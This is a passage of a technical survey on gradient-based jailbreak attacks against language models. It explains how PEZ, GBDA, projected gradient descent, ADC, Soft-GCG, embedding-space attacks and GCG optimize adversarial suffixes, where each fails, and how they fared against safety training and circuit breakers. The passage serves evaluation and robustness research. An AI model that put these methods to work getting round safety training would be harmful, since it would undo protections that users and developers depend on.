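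Turning PEZ into a jailbreak attack mostly means changing the loss to the token-forcing loss and placing the optimized tokens after a harmful request. Zou and colleagues ran 16 random starts for each request and kept the best at the end. They used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, with a learning rate that fell over the run. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) followed their adaptation in a benchmark of 18 red-teaming methods. PEZ has done poorly as a jailbreak attack. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* also reports that it underperformed, but gives no figures.

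Jailbreaking may just be a harder task. An image prompt that is partly right gets partial credit, but a model usually still refuses when a suffix makes refusal only slightly less likely.

### Nearest token versus random draw

The straight-through estimator of the previous section draws a token from a probability distribution. PEZ has no distribution, which changes both passes.

| | Straight-through over a distribution | PEZ |
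|---|---|---|
| Stored at each position | A score for every token in the vocabulary | One vector in embedding space |
| Token the model receives | A random draw | The nearest token |
| Derivative in the backward pass | That of the probabilities | The identity, in place of zero |
| Source of the mismatch | The slope at the drawn token stands in for true differences in loss | The slope at the nearest token moves a vector that lies elsewhere |

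As a function of the continuous vectors, the loss that PEZ evaluates has a true gradient of zero almost everywhere, so strictly speaking the whole update is bias. This is a weak criticism, because the true gradient would give the search no direction. PEZ also has no variance once the request and the starting point are fixed, so only a new starting point can change the result for a given request.

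A randomized version of rounding connects the two methods. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator*, describe it for image networks that round their internal vectors to entries in a learned table. Applied to tokens with embeddings $v_j$, it draws token $j$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert e - v_j \rVert^2}{2\tau}\right).$$

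As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, the randomized method matches PEZ in the forward pass, where the draw becomes the nearest token, but not in the backward pass. Differentiating the average embedding shows that straight-through would multiply the token's slope by $\mathrm{Cov}(v)/\tau$, where $\mathrm{Cov}(v)$ is the covariance of the drawn embedding. This factor shrinks to zero everywhere except at the boundaries between tokens, whereas PEZ uses the identity everywhere.

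The proof that the straight-through estimator is unbiased for a first-order approximation of the gradient doesn't cover PEZ, because the proof relies on averaging over draws with known probabilities. ReinMax's correction also requires those probabilities.

The results that do carry over are those that depend only on where an attack computes its gradients. If the loss is flat around every token, PEZ never moves. Bai and colleagues give another example, with allowed values of $-1$ and $1$ and two possible losses:

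$$f_1(x) = |x + 0.5| - 0.5, \qquad f_2(x) = |x - 0.5| - 0.5.$$

Both losses have slope $-1$ at $x=-1$ and slope $+1$ at $x=1$, but $f_1$ is lowest at $-1$ and $f_2$ is lowest at $1$. A method that uses only these slopes must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong on one of them.

PEZ can also move in the wrong direction on the curved loss from the previous section, which has slope $+1$ at token A and $-2$ at the better token B. If the continuous vector starts nearer to A, each update moves it farther from B. The direction depends on which token is nearer, whereas with random draws it depended on B's probability.

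### Updates too small to change the token

An update changes the suffix only when it moves a continuous vector into another token's region. Suppose embeddings are one-dimensional, with token A at 0 and token B at 1, so the boundary between their regions is at 0.5. The search starts at A, where the slope is $-0.08$, which correctly indicates that B is better. The table shows 500 steps of plain gradient descent.

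| Method | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Round after every step, discard the remainder | 0.02 | Returns to 0 each time; tries only A |
| PEZ | 0.01 | Reaches 0.40; tries only A |
| PEZ, rate falling to zero along a cosine curve | 0.02 at first | Reaches 0.40; tries only A |
| PEZ | 0.02 | Crosses 0.5 at step 313; tries B |

In the first three runs, the model processes the same suffix 500 times and the loss never changes. An evaluator could wrongly conclude that the model resists the attack, even though the gradient pointed in the right direction throughout.

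The method that discards the remainder would need a learning rate above 6.25 to move at all. Wen and colleagues designed PEZ to avoid this kind of stagnation. The learning rates they tried are consistent with this explanation, ranging from 0.1 to 0.5 for PEZ and from 1 to 10 for the methods that round every time.

Small gradients are much less of a problem with Adam because, when the slope is constant, each step is about as long as the learning rate, whatever the slope's size. Even the run at 0.01 would cross the boundary after about 50 steps, so slow movement is an unlikely explanation for the failures Zou and colleagues observed.

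Adam can overshoot. At Wen and colleagues' learning rate of 0.1, the first step changes every coordinate by about 0.1, which moves a 4,096-dimensional embedding a distance of about 6.4. Whether that step skips over useful tokens depends on how far apart the model's embeddings are, so a rate tuned on one model may work badly on another. Ben-Tov and Sharif used 0.1 for all four models in their comparison.

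### Oscillation between tokens

PEZ can also switch tokens without making progress. With either of Bai and colleagues' losses, a vector that starts at 0.3 has 1 as its nearest allowed value. The slope there is $+1$, so the vector moves down. Once it passes 0, the nearest value is $-1$, where the slope is $-1$, so the vector moves back up and continues to hover around 0 indefinitely.

Researchers know this behavior well from training networks with low-precision weights. According to *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training* (2022), a weight near its best value tends to bounce across the boundary between two permitted levels without settling on the better one. *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization* (2025) traces the bouncing in a linear model to the straight-through gradient, which changes sign at the boundary and pushes the weight back toward it from both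 sides.

*Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution* (2026) describes a method that keeps weights from piling up near the boundaries. The method lowered the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of a 95-million-parameter language model with one-bit weights from 51.1 to 46.1.

These results are for weights, and tokens may behave differently. A weight has at most two neighboring levels, while a token's region can border many others, so a PEZ vector may move to a third token or follow a longer cycle. PEZ also updates every position at once, so several tokens may change in the same step, even though each position's gradient is calculated with the other tokens held fixed.

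Theoretical results give little assurance that the search will converge. Bai and colleagues show that BinaryConnect, the version of this rule for weights of $+1$ and $-1$, converges to a fixed point only under very strict conditions. In *Demystifying and Generalizing BinaryConnect* (2021), Dockhorn, Yu and colleagues prove convergence results for a broader family of methods. Even a search that converges can stop at a suffix that doesn't jailbreak the model.

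Oscillation does less harm if the attacker keeps the best suffix seen so far. In the example above, the search tries both values, so comparing their losses gives the right answer for either function. PEZ, as Wen and colleagues wrote it, returns the tokens nearest to the final embeddings. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) instead returns the best-scoring prompt of the run.

### Gradients applied far from where they were computed

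PEZ computes its gradient at a token and applies it to a vector that may lie far away. Huh and colleagues measure this mismatch in their image networks with the "gradient gap", the size of the difference between the gradient at the continuous point and the gradient at its rounded version. In the notation used here,

$$\Delta = \big\lVert \nabla L(e) - \nabla L(\mathrm{Proj}(e)) \big\rVert.$$

If the gradient changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the gap is at most $K$ times the distance from the vector to its token.

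Image networks of this kind normally limit that distance with a commitment loss, a penalty that pulls the continuous vectors and the table entries toward each other. PEZ has no such penalty, and the target model's embedding table is frozen. Ben-Tov and Sharif's version includes weight decay, but that shrinks the vectors toward zero rather than toward any token's embedding.

*Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick* (2024) points out that the straight-through estimator moves all vectors assigned to the same codebook entry by the same amount in the same direction, however far each is from that entry. The paper proposes an update that varies with a vector's position.

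Distance matters because the vectors are running totals of past updates. Suppose the slope at token A is $+1$ for the first 200 steps, with a learning rate of 0.01. The vector drifts from 0 to $-2$, though the suffix still contains A. Then another position changes its token, and the slope at A becomes $-1$, which favors B. The vector needs 250 more steps to reach the boundary at 0.5, which is half of a 500-step run. During those steps, the position keeps token A because of gradients computed on the earlier suffix.

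Wen and colleagues regard the accumulation as an advantage because it makes the search less sensitive to the learning rate and to noise in the data. Their argument is good when applied to prompt tuning, where each step uses a different random batch of examples, but weaker for an attack on a single request, where the data are the same at every step.

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) provides some evidence that distances in a language model's embedding space are large enough to matter. It describes an attack that optimizes input embeddings without rounding them to tokens during the search. Rounding them afterward made the attack ineffective, because the nearest tokens were often farther away than it could tolerate. This was not a straight-through attack, so the result doesn't show how far PEZ's vectors typically drift.

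### What the forward pass gets right

PEZ computes every loss on a sequence of real tokens, so the loss has no discretization gap. The continuous vectors may be far from any token, but the model never processes them. If the gradients are poor, the search finds poor suffixes and the recorded losses are high.

Two implementation details can still make the recorded loss differ from that of the final result. First, the original algorithm updates the vectors once more after its last loss computation, so it may return tokens it never scored. Second, an attacker who can send only text must turn the tokens into a string, which the model's tokenizer may split differently. Ben-Tov and Sharif list a filter for this problem in their version of GCG but none in their version of PEZ. An evaluator can fix both problems by saving the best suffix and scoring it again from its text.

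### The missing measurement

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of straight-through bias on a large language model's input tokens. Huh and colleagues measured their gradient gap in image networks that train together with their tables, and the oscillation studies track weights.

These measurements would take too little compute to explain their absence. For straight-through over a distribution, a researcher could fix all but one suffix position and compute the exact gradient on Llama 2 with about as much compute as 60 GCG steps. PEZ has no expected loss to compare against, but measuring its gradient gap would take one extra backward pass per step. The researcher could also log how often each position changes its token, how often it returns to an earlier one, and how far its vector lies from the nearest embedding.

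Huh and colleagues warn that the gradient gap can fall to zero when a network has collapsed onto a few table entries, which is a failure of training. In PEZ, a small gap would show only that the update resembles ordinary gradient descent on the continuous vectors, but the attacker needs a low loss on tokens. Until someone takes these measurements, we can't tell from the success rate alone whether a PEZ run failed because of a misleading gradient, a badly chosen learning rate or a search that kept returning to the same few suffixes.

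## Relaxed attacks and the discretization gap

PEZ runs the model only on real tokens, so its losses are accurate, but its gradients are less reliable. Relaxed attacks run the model on weighted mixtures of tokens. One backward pass gives the exact gradient for these mixtures, but converting them to text can weaken the attack.

### Two ways to make the search continuous

Suppose the attacker assigns a probability to every token at every suffix position. One option is to draw real strings from these probabilities and minimize their average loss. The other is to feed the probabilities into the model as mixing weights and minimize the loss of that one mixed input. Write $\pi$ for the probabilities at all positions, $z$ for a real string drawn from them and $L$ for the loss. The two objectives are

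$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\left[L(z)\right], \qquad M(\pi) = L(\pi).$$

They agree whenever each position puts all its weight on one token, and they can differ everywhere else.

As in the earlier single-token case, the expected loss $J$ has the same minimum as the discrete problem, whatever the model. *Smoothing Binary Optimization* (2025) states this result for binary choices. *Multinoulli Extension* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers choices from separate groups, such as one token per position, and shows that a solution can be rounded without making the objective worse, whatever the objective. $J$ is linear in one position's probabilities when the others stay fixed, so moving all of that position's probability to its best token can't raise $J$. Doing this for each position in turn gives a single string whose loss is no higher than the original expected loss.

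The mixed-input loss $M$ can go lower than any real string. Take two tokens again, A at $x=0$ and B at $x=1$, and let the loss of a mixture with weight $x$ on B be

$$h(x) = 1 - 2.5x + 2x^2.$$

| Weight or probability $x$ on B | Expected loss | Mixed-input loss $h(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (token A) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 0.625 | 0.688 | 0.219 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.250 |
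| 1 (token B) | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Gradient descent on $h$ stops at $x=0.625$ with a loss of 0.219. Rounding to B raises the loss to 0.5, so the discretization gap is 0.281.

In this example, rounding at least picks the better of the two tokens, but with more tokens it can miss the best one. Suppose a third token C has loss 0.3, and adding C to a mixture of A and B never brings the loss below 0.219. The best mixture still contains only A and B, so it rounds to B, even though C has a lower loss.

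Minimizing the expected loss avoids this problem, but its exact gradient takes far too much computation (see the section on estimators), and the expected loss has local minima of its own. Suppose a suffix has two positions, each holding A or B. The string AA has loss 0.5, AB and BA have loss 1, and BB has loss 0. If both positions start with a 20% probability of B, gradient descent lowers both probabilities to zero and settles on AA. In *Improved Gradient-Based Optimization Over Discrete Distributions*, Andriyash, Vahdat and Macready (2018) note that during such a search the distribution typically collapses to one point, which is a local minimum of the loss.

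Attackers mostly use the mixed-input loss because it is easy to differentiate. Guo and colleagues define GBDA's goal as the expected loss over real strings, then replace it with the average loss of random mixtures. *Invertible Gaussian Reparameterization* (2019) points out that this kind of replacement relaxes the objective as well as the distribution.

The attacker gives up a guarantee by minimizing the mixed-input loss instead of the expected loss. If the expected loss is 0.3, some real string has a loss of 0.3 or less, and drawing enough strings will find one, but with a mixed-input loss of 0.3, every real string could have a loss of 5. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) warns of a similar problem in variational inference, a method of fitting probabilistic models, where the relaxed objective is no longer a valid bound on the quantity of interest.

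### What a search over mixtures can prove

Every real suffix is also a mixture, with all its weight on one token at each position. The lowest loss over mixtures therefore can't exceed the lowest loss over real suffixes:

$$\min_\pi M(\pi) \le \min_z L(z).$$

A proof that no mixed input of 20 positions jailbreaks the model would also prove that no real 20-token suffix does. But a model could be robust to every real suffix even when no such proof is possible. If an attacker in the example above needs a loss below 0.4, neither A nor B succeeds, but many mixtures do.

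Gradient descent can't provide the proof, because the lowest loss it finds is only an upper bound on the minimum. On the curved loss from the section on estimators, $f(x) = 1 + x - 1.5x^2$, a search over mixtures that starts at $x=0.1$ moves to token A and stops at a loss of 1, although token B has a loss of 0.5. The discretization gap is zero because the search ends on a real token, but the null result is still wrong.

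An evaluator can learn more from a failed relaxed attack by recording the loss before and after conversion. If the loss on mixtures stayed high, better rounding would probably not have helped, because either the search got stuck or the model has no weakness of this type. If the loss on mixtures fell and then rose on conversion, the search found a low-loss mixture, but the rounded suffix doesn't reproduce that low loss. Rounding can also lower the loss, which makes the gap negative. At $x=0.9$, for example, the curved loss is 0.685 on the mixture and 0.5 on B.

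### How large the gap is

*JANUS* (2026), which describes an attack on text-to-image models, gives a formal limit on the gap. If the objective changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance in embedding space, the expected error from rounding is at most

$$K \times \text{the average distance from the optimized vectors to valid token embeddings}.$$

*JANUS* keeps the distance small by centering its random search on the embeddings of real tokens. The limit is useful only if $K$ is small, but for a large language model $K$ is hard to compute and may be enormous.

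*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that an attack can be lost in rounding to tokens even when its vectors stay close to token embeddings. The attack adds no suffix and instead adjusts the embeddings of the harmful request itself, with a penalty for moving far from the originals. The adjusted vectors jailbroke the models, but on all four, converting each vector to its nearest token returned the original request word for word. The models' behavior had changed from refusal to compliance within the region that rounds to the original tokens, so nearest-token rounding could not have preserved the effect.

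*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* measures the gap directly, for an attack that keeps a reasoning model from finishing its answer. After conversion to the nearest token, the loss typically returned to its level before optimization. The researchers then tried to make the attack survive conversion:

- They added random noise to the vector at every step, to find a solution that tolerates displacement. Optimization still converged with noise of standard deviation 0.2, ten times the spread of the model's own embedding values, but the converted token failed at every noise level.
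- They converted the vector to its nearest token every 300 steps and resumed from there. The loss recovered each time, then jumped again at the next conversion, and the jumps didn't shrink.
- They measured distance in other ways, including cosine similarity, with no better result.

The noise result distinguishes tolerance to random displacement from tolerance to the particular displacement that rounding causes. However, the two tests with noise and periodic conversion used a single vector, which only a single real token could replace. Perhaps no token has the same effect, in which case no conversion method could have succeeded. Testing every token in the vocabulary would settle this.

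Nasr and colleagues also say this conversion makes gradient attacks brittle, but that explanation fits relaxed attacks better than GCG, the gradient attack they used.

### GBDA

Guo and colleagues designed GBDA to fool text classifiers, and later researchers gave it the token-forcing loss. It stores a score for every token at every position and works as follows:

1. Add Gumbel noise to the scores, divide by a temperature and apply the softmax, which gives a mixture at each position.
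2. Average the token embeddings with these weights, run the model and compute the loss.
3. Pass the gradient back through the softmax and update the scores with Adam.
4. After the last update, draw real strings from the probabilities that the scores define, and test each one on the model.

In the original experiments, GBDA made 100 updates, each averaged over ten noisy mixtures, and then sampled up to 100 strings, stopping at the first success.

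GBDA uses a low temperature to bring each noisy mixture close to a real string, which limits the gap but raises gradient variance, as described earlier for Gumbel-softmax.

A low temperature also doesn't concentrate the attack's probabilities on one string. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that each draw can be close to real tokens even when the probabilities it is sampled from are spread out. If the top token at each of 20 positions has a probability of 0.9, a draw contains all 20 top tokens 12% of the time, and 100 draws will almost certainly include that string. If the probability is 0.5, the chance per draw is about one in a million. Spread-out probabilities are a problem when only a few of the strings they allow are jailbreaks, but not when most are.

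The classifier attacks had an advantage because their search began near real text. Guo and colleagues took an existing text and, at each position, gave the original token a score of 12 or 15 and every other token a score of zero. In a vocabulary of 32,000, those scores give the original token a probability of 84% or 99%. When Geisler and colleagues tested GBDA as a jailbreak attack, they started it from random values.

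### Projected gradient descent

Geisler and colleagues optimize the mixing weights directly, without noise or scores. Each position has a list of nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The set of all such lists is called the simplex, and its corners are the one-hot vectors.

A gradient step usually moves the weights off the simplex, so the attack projects them back to the nearest point on it. The projection subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets any negative result to zero. For example, weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.05 become 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The projection alone removes many tokens from the mixture.

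The attack then limits how spread out the remaining weights are, as measured by the Gini index, $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$. The index is 0 for a single token and approaches 1 for an even mixture of many. If the index exceeds a target, the attack moves the weights away from an even split until they meet it. For example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have an index of 0.48; with a target of 0.32, they would become 0.8 and 0.2. (The paper's pseudocode instead rescales the weights when they are already more concentrated than the target, which looks like a slip because it would spread them out again.) The target varies over the run so that the attack can alternate between exploring and committing.

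Finally, the attack takes the token with the largest weight at each position, computes the loss of the resulting discrete suffix, and saves the suffix if it is the best so far. If many steps pass without an improvement, the search restarts from the saved suffix. The attack can also change the suffix's length by gradually adding tokens to the model's attention computation or removing them.

Projected gradient descent has no sampling noise, so it computes the exact gradient of the loss on the mixed input, but the attacker cares about the loss on discrete tokens. The control on the spread of the weights can also undo part of a gradient step, because it moves the weights without regard to the loss.

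The spread control contributes little when measured directly. On Vicuna, the average loss was 0.092 with neither variable length nor spread control, 0.085 with variable length alone, and 0.078 with both. The last improvement is smaller than the standard error of about 0.01. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of their gain over GBDA to the choice of relaxation. In one example run, the number of tokens with nonzero weight fell from about 65,000 per position to about 10, but many steps could still pass before the attack found a better real suffix.

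Checking a real suffix at every step stops the attack from returning a suffix it has never scored, but doesn't shrink the gap. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) keeps this check but changes the loss. At each step, it samples replies to the current real suffix and uses them in the objective. Because it samples replies rather than suffixes, the sampling doesn't remove the error from relaxing the suffix. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) tries to reduce the gap by adding a regularization term to the loss on the relaxed embeddings. The gradient of any such term competes with the gradient of the attack's objective.

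### Adaptive dense-to-sparse optimization

*Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* introduces ADC, which ties the amount of mixing to the attack's progress. Its authors found that rounding an unconstrained mixture makes the loss rise sharply, because the optimized weights are usually spread over many tokens. ADC begins with random mixtures of the whole vocabulary and repeats these steps:

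1. Compute the loss and gradient on the current mixtures, and update the weights.
2. Count the target tokens that the model currently predicts wrongly, and call the count $m$.
3. Keep about $e^m$ of the largest weights at each position, set the others to zero, and rescale the rest to sum to 1.
4. Round to real tokens, let the model reply, and stop if the reply is a jailbreak.

With ten wrong predictions, the rule keeps about 22,000 tokens per position, which is hardly a constraint. With two it keeps about seven, and with none it keeps one. When $e^m$ isn't a whole number, ADC varies the count between positions. With one wrong prediction, $e^1 \approx 2.7$, so 14 of the 20 positions keep three tokens and 6 keep two.

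The schedule matters a great deal on some models. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ADC succeeded on 96.2% of requests with the adaptive rule, but with a fixed number of tokens per position it succeeded on 29.0% with one token, 62.3% with two and none with three. On Vicuna, three tokens per position worked almost as well as the adaptive rule, so the effect of a given amount of mixing here depended on the model.

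ADC also avoids the softmax, for a reason that applies to GBDA and Soft-GCG. If a softmax turns scores $w_k$ into weights $z_k$, and $g_k$ is the slope of the loss with respect to $z_k$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = z_k \Big( g_k - \sum_j z_j g_j \Big).$$

A token whose weight is near zero gets almost no gradient, however useful it would be. ADC updates the weights directly, so a token whose weight it has set to zero can return in the next step. This problem is less serious for attacks that use Adam, such as GBDA and Soft-GCG, because Adam enlarges gradients that are consistently small.

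Cutting the weights so severely makes each gradient less useful, because the gradient describes the loss only near a mixture of a few tokens. ADC compensates with heavy momentum, which carries past gradients into each update. At the default momentum of 0.99, a gradient from 100 steps ago still has 37% of its original influence. Without momentum, success on Llama 2 falls from 96.2% to 4.0%. Like PEZ's running total, momentum preserves gradients from earlier suffixes, but unlike in PEZ, their influence fades.

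ADC's fixed learning rate slows the last part of the search, when the loss is already low. A variant, ADC+, therefore runs GCG from its best suffix for up to 100 steps if the relaxed search fails.

### Soft-GCG

*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* reuses GBDA's scores and Gumbel noise but lowers the temperature during the search. Its attack, Soft-GCG, mixes embeddings, computes the loss and updates the scores with Adam, without testing token swaps as GCG does. At the end, it picks the highest-scoring token at each position.

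The paper describes two temperature schedules. The linear one lowers the temperature from 2.0 to 0.1. The other lowers it in three phases: from 2.5 to 1.0 over the first half of the run, from 1.0 to 0.5 over the next quarter, and from 0.5 to 0.01 over the last. Early on, broad mixtures let the search cover many tokens at once, and the final cooling pushes each mixture toward a real token.

The effect on the gradient depends on how close the leading tokens' scores are. For two tokens, the table gives the derivative of the leading token's weight with respect to its score at the temperatures that divide the three phases.

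| Temperature | Weight on leader, noisy scores 1 apart | Derivative, scores 1 apart | Derivative, scores tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | less than $10^{-41}$ | 25 |

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes the mixture more like a real token without degrading the gradient. The last phase of cooling closes nearly all of the remaining gap between each mixture and a real token, but the gradient vanishes except where tokens are nearly tied, and there it becomes very large. By then the search can do little to correct a poor choice of tokens.

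The final suffix may also differ from the ones the model processed late in the run. At a temperature of 0.01, each noisy mixture is almost a real string, but the noise still influences which string it is. Soft-GCG returns the string with the highest scores before noise is added. If the scores are still close together, the model may have processed that string rarely or never.

The experiments suggest that the discretization gap wasn't a serious problem on Llama-2-7B-Chat. If conversion to discrete tokens had left a large gap, adding GCG steps after the relaxed search should have worked better than spending all the steps on Soft-GCG, but it didn't. The evidence is indirect, though, because the comparison counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and the longer runs produced only one suffix per configuration.

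### Attacks that never convert to text

An embedding-space attack replaces the suffix with freely chosen vectors and feeds them straight into the model. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, update the vectors $e$ with step size $\alpha$ by

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla L(e_t)\right)$$

and place no limit on how far they move. Mixtures of tokens can reach only weighted averages of token embeddings, but these vectors can lie anywhere. Only someone who runs the model can submit them, so the attack is a realistic threat to open-weight models and not to a chat service that accepts text.

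A successful embedding-space attack is little evidence that a model can be jailbroken with text. The attacks in *Soft Prompt Threats* eventually succeeded on nearly every request for every model tested, so success doesn't distinguish models that are easy to jailbreak with text from models that are hard. Failure could in principle be more informative, because the attack's search space includes every real suffix, but in practice failure has been a sign of a weak attack.

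The clearest case concerns circuit breakers, a training method meant to interrupt harmful output inside the model. In the evaluation in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), an embedding-space attack succeeded 15.7% of the time on a protected Mistral model and 9.6% on a protected Llama 3 model. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) changed this attack in three ways. They replaced ordinary gradient descent, which was very sensitive to its learning rate, with the signed update above. They started from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of identical letters, because the models had been continuing with those letters after the target string. These two changes raised success to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama 3. When they also had the model reply every five steps, for up to 20 replies per request, success reached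 100% on both models.

Schwinn and Geisler got their results without tuning, so the low success rates in the original evaluation reflected the attack's settings. They recommend embedding-space attacks as a sanity check because an unrestricted continuous attack should nearly always succeed. If it fails, an evaluator should suspect the attack first. Passing the check shows that the loss and its gradient work on continuous inputs, but not that the attacker can find real tokens.

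Some evidence suggests that the results of attacks on vectors and on text are correlated across models. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compares both kinds of attack on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that researchers had trained to forget hazardous biology. When embedding-space attacks recovered more knowledge from a version, text attacks tended to recover more too. All 65 versions share a base model and a handful of training methods, so they are far from independent. The correlations were weaker for a text attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept from most of the team, and the paper lists only pruning and harmless fine-tuning as still clearly predictive. The researchers found no reliable correlation with single-turn text attacks across nine models with varying resistance to jailbreaks, though nine is too few to rule one out.

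Adversarial training also links embedding-space attacks to text attacks. Xhonneux (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, trained five models to refuse under embedding-space attacks, and the models then resisted the text attacks GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR better. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical reason, a bound on the harm from text jailbreaks that falls as the perturbations used in training grow. GCG's lower success is itself a null result, and training on perturbed embeddings could have made its gradients less useful without removing the jailbreaks. The improvement against AutoDAN and PAIR is harder to explain that way because neither depends on the target's gradients. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has another language model rewrite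 them.

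## Discrete search and the accuracy of token gradients

GCG has no discretization gap, but it still uses a gradient to select which tokens to try. How we should interpret a failed GCG run therefore depends on how well the gradient identifies good tokens, and on how much worse the search performs when the gradient identifies them poorly.

### From HotFlip to GCG

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a classifier that read news stories one character at a time and sorted them into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" moved one story from World to Sci/Tech. To find the best single change exactly, an attacker would have to run the classifier on every possible character at every position. HotFlip predicts the effects of all these changes from one forward and one backward pass.

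The same prediction works for tokens. Suppose a suffix position holds token $a$, with embedding $v_a$, and the attacker considers replacing it with token $b$, with embedding $v_b$. The straight-line approximation behind the straight-through estimator gives

$$\mathcal{L}(b) - \mathcal{L}(a) \approx (v_b - v_a) \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(a).$$

The token gradient has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, and the entry for $b$ is $v_b \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(a)$. The predicted change in loss from replacing $a$ with $b$ is the entry for $b$ minus the entry for $a$, so the token with the lowest entry is predicted to be the best replacement.

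The linearization error is the difference between the predicted change and the true one. If the gradient changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the error is at most

$$\tfrac{K}{2}\, \lVert v_b - v_a \rVert^2,$$

so doubling the distance between two tokens can quadruple the error.

HotFlip uses these predictions to choose its changes. It keeps the ten most promising partial sequences of changes, scoring each by adding up the predictions for its changes. The attack fooled the news classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when the wrong label had to have a confidence of at least 0.9.

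*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) added a check against the true objective. It searches for short prompts that reveal what a language model already knows, such as whether a movie review is positive. At each step, it picks one position in the prompt and uses the gradient to list the most promising tokens for it (10 or 100 in the sentiment experiments). It then runs the model once with each listed token and keeps the best.

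GCG also changes the search by considering every position at each step. AutoPrompt commits to a position before testing whether any swap there helps, while GCG can take the best swap it finds anywhere in the suffix. Zou and colleagues compared the two methods at the same number of model runs per step. When the task was to make a model output an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna and AutoPrompt on 25%. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%. The gap was smaller on the easier task of getting any compliant reply from Llama 2, where GCG succeeded 56% of the time and AutoPrompt 45%.

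### The GCG loop

With Zou and colleagues' settings, GCG starts from a suffix of 20 arbitrary tokens and repeats these steps 500 times:

1. Run the model forward and backward once on the current suffix, which gives the token gradient at all 20 positions.
2. At each position, list the 256 tokens with the most negative entries.
3. Build 512 candidate suffixes. Each one copies the current suffix, then replaces the token at a random position with a random token from that position's list.
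4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its true loss.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest true loss the new suffix.

The gradient affects only the lists in step 2. They hold 5,120 of the 640,000 possible single swaps, or 0.8%, and each iteration tests about a tenth of these swaps. The search then picks the tested swap with the lowest true loss. In the published algorithm, the resulting suffix replaces the current one even if its loss is higher, so the search can escape some local minima but can also increase the loss.

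### How much gradient error GCG tolerates

GCG does not use the size of the gradient's entries or the order of the tokens within each list, so an error in the gradient matters only if it moves useful tokens off the lists. In the two-token example, where the gradient at A points away from the better token B, GCG would still switch to B if it tested B.

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, tested this tolerance by replacing GCG's exact gradient with one predicted from the model's internal state by linear regression. They left the rest of GCG unchanged. On 320 requests, GCG with predicted gradients succeeded 50.9% of the time on Qwen2.5-3B, against 49.4% with exact gradients. On Llama-2-7B it succeeded 19.4% of the time, against 17.2%. The predictions were probably far from exact, since a similar predictor for embedding-space attacks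 on Qwen2.5-3B had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 with the true gradient.

This result could mean that GCG works with a rough gradient or that it hardly needs a gradient at all. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because its random baseline was a single random suffix with no search. The runs were also short, at 25 steps.

Gradient error can still cause GCG to miss useful tokens. A token ranked 257th at its position cannot be tested at that step, even if it would produce a jailbreak immediately. The ranking changes whenever the suffix changes, so the token may rank high enough later, but GCG will never test a token that the gradient consistently ranks too low.

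The extreme case is the rounding step from the section on estimators, which makes the gradient zero, so all tokens tie. Depending on how the software breaks ties, GCG could list the same 256 tokens at every step and never test the other 31,744. It would then do worse than a search that picked tokens at random.

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) describes a partial remedy for inaccurate token gradients, used in an attack that plants passages in a search system's document collection. If none of the top-ranked tokens improves the loss, the next step tests the next tier of the ranking. The search can then find good tokens that the gradient ranked low, but it needs more steps.

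### Random search

Random search needs no gradient. It changes some tokens at random, computes the true loss, and keeps the change if the loss falls. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), each iteration changes a few neighboring tokens at a random position in the suffix. The attack also used a carefully written prompt template, which reached 100% success on GPT-3.5 Turbo without search, so its success rates are weak evidence of how well random search works alone.

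Random search doesn't use gradients, so neither a misleading gradient nor a defense that hides gradients can affect it. It is equally likely to test any token at each step, but most of its tests go to useless tokens. If one swap in 1,000 lowers the loss, a batch of 512 random swaps has a 40% chance of containing at least one that does. If drawing swaps from a shortlist chosen by gradient raised the share of useful swaps to three in 1,000, the chance would be 79%. Researchers can measure whether real token gradients provide an advantage like this.

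### Measuring the ranking

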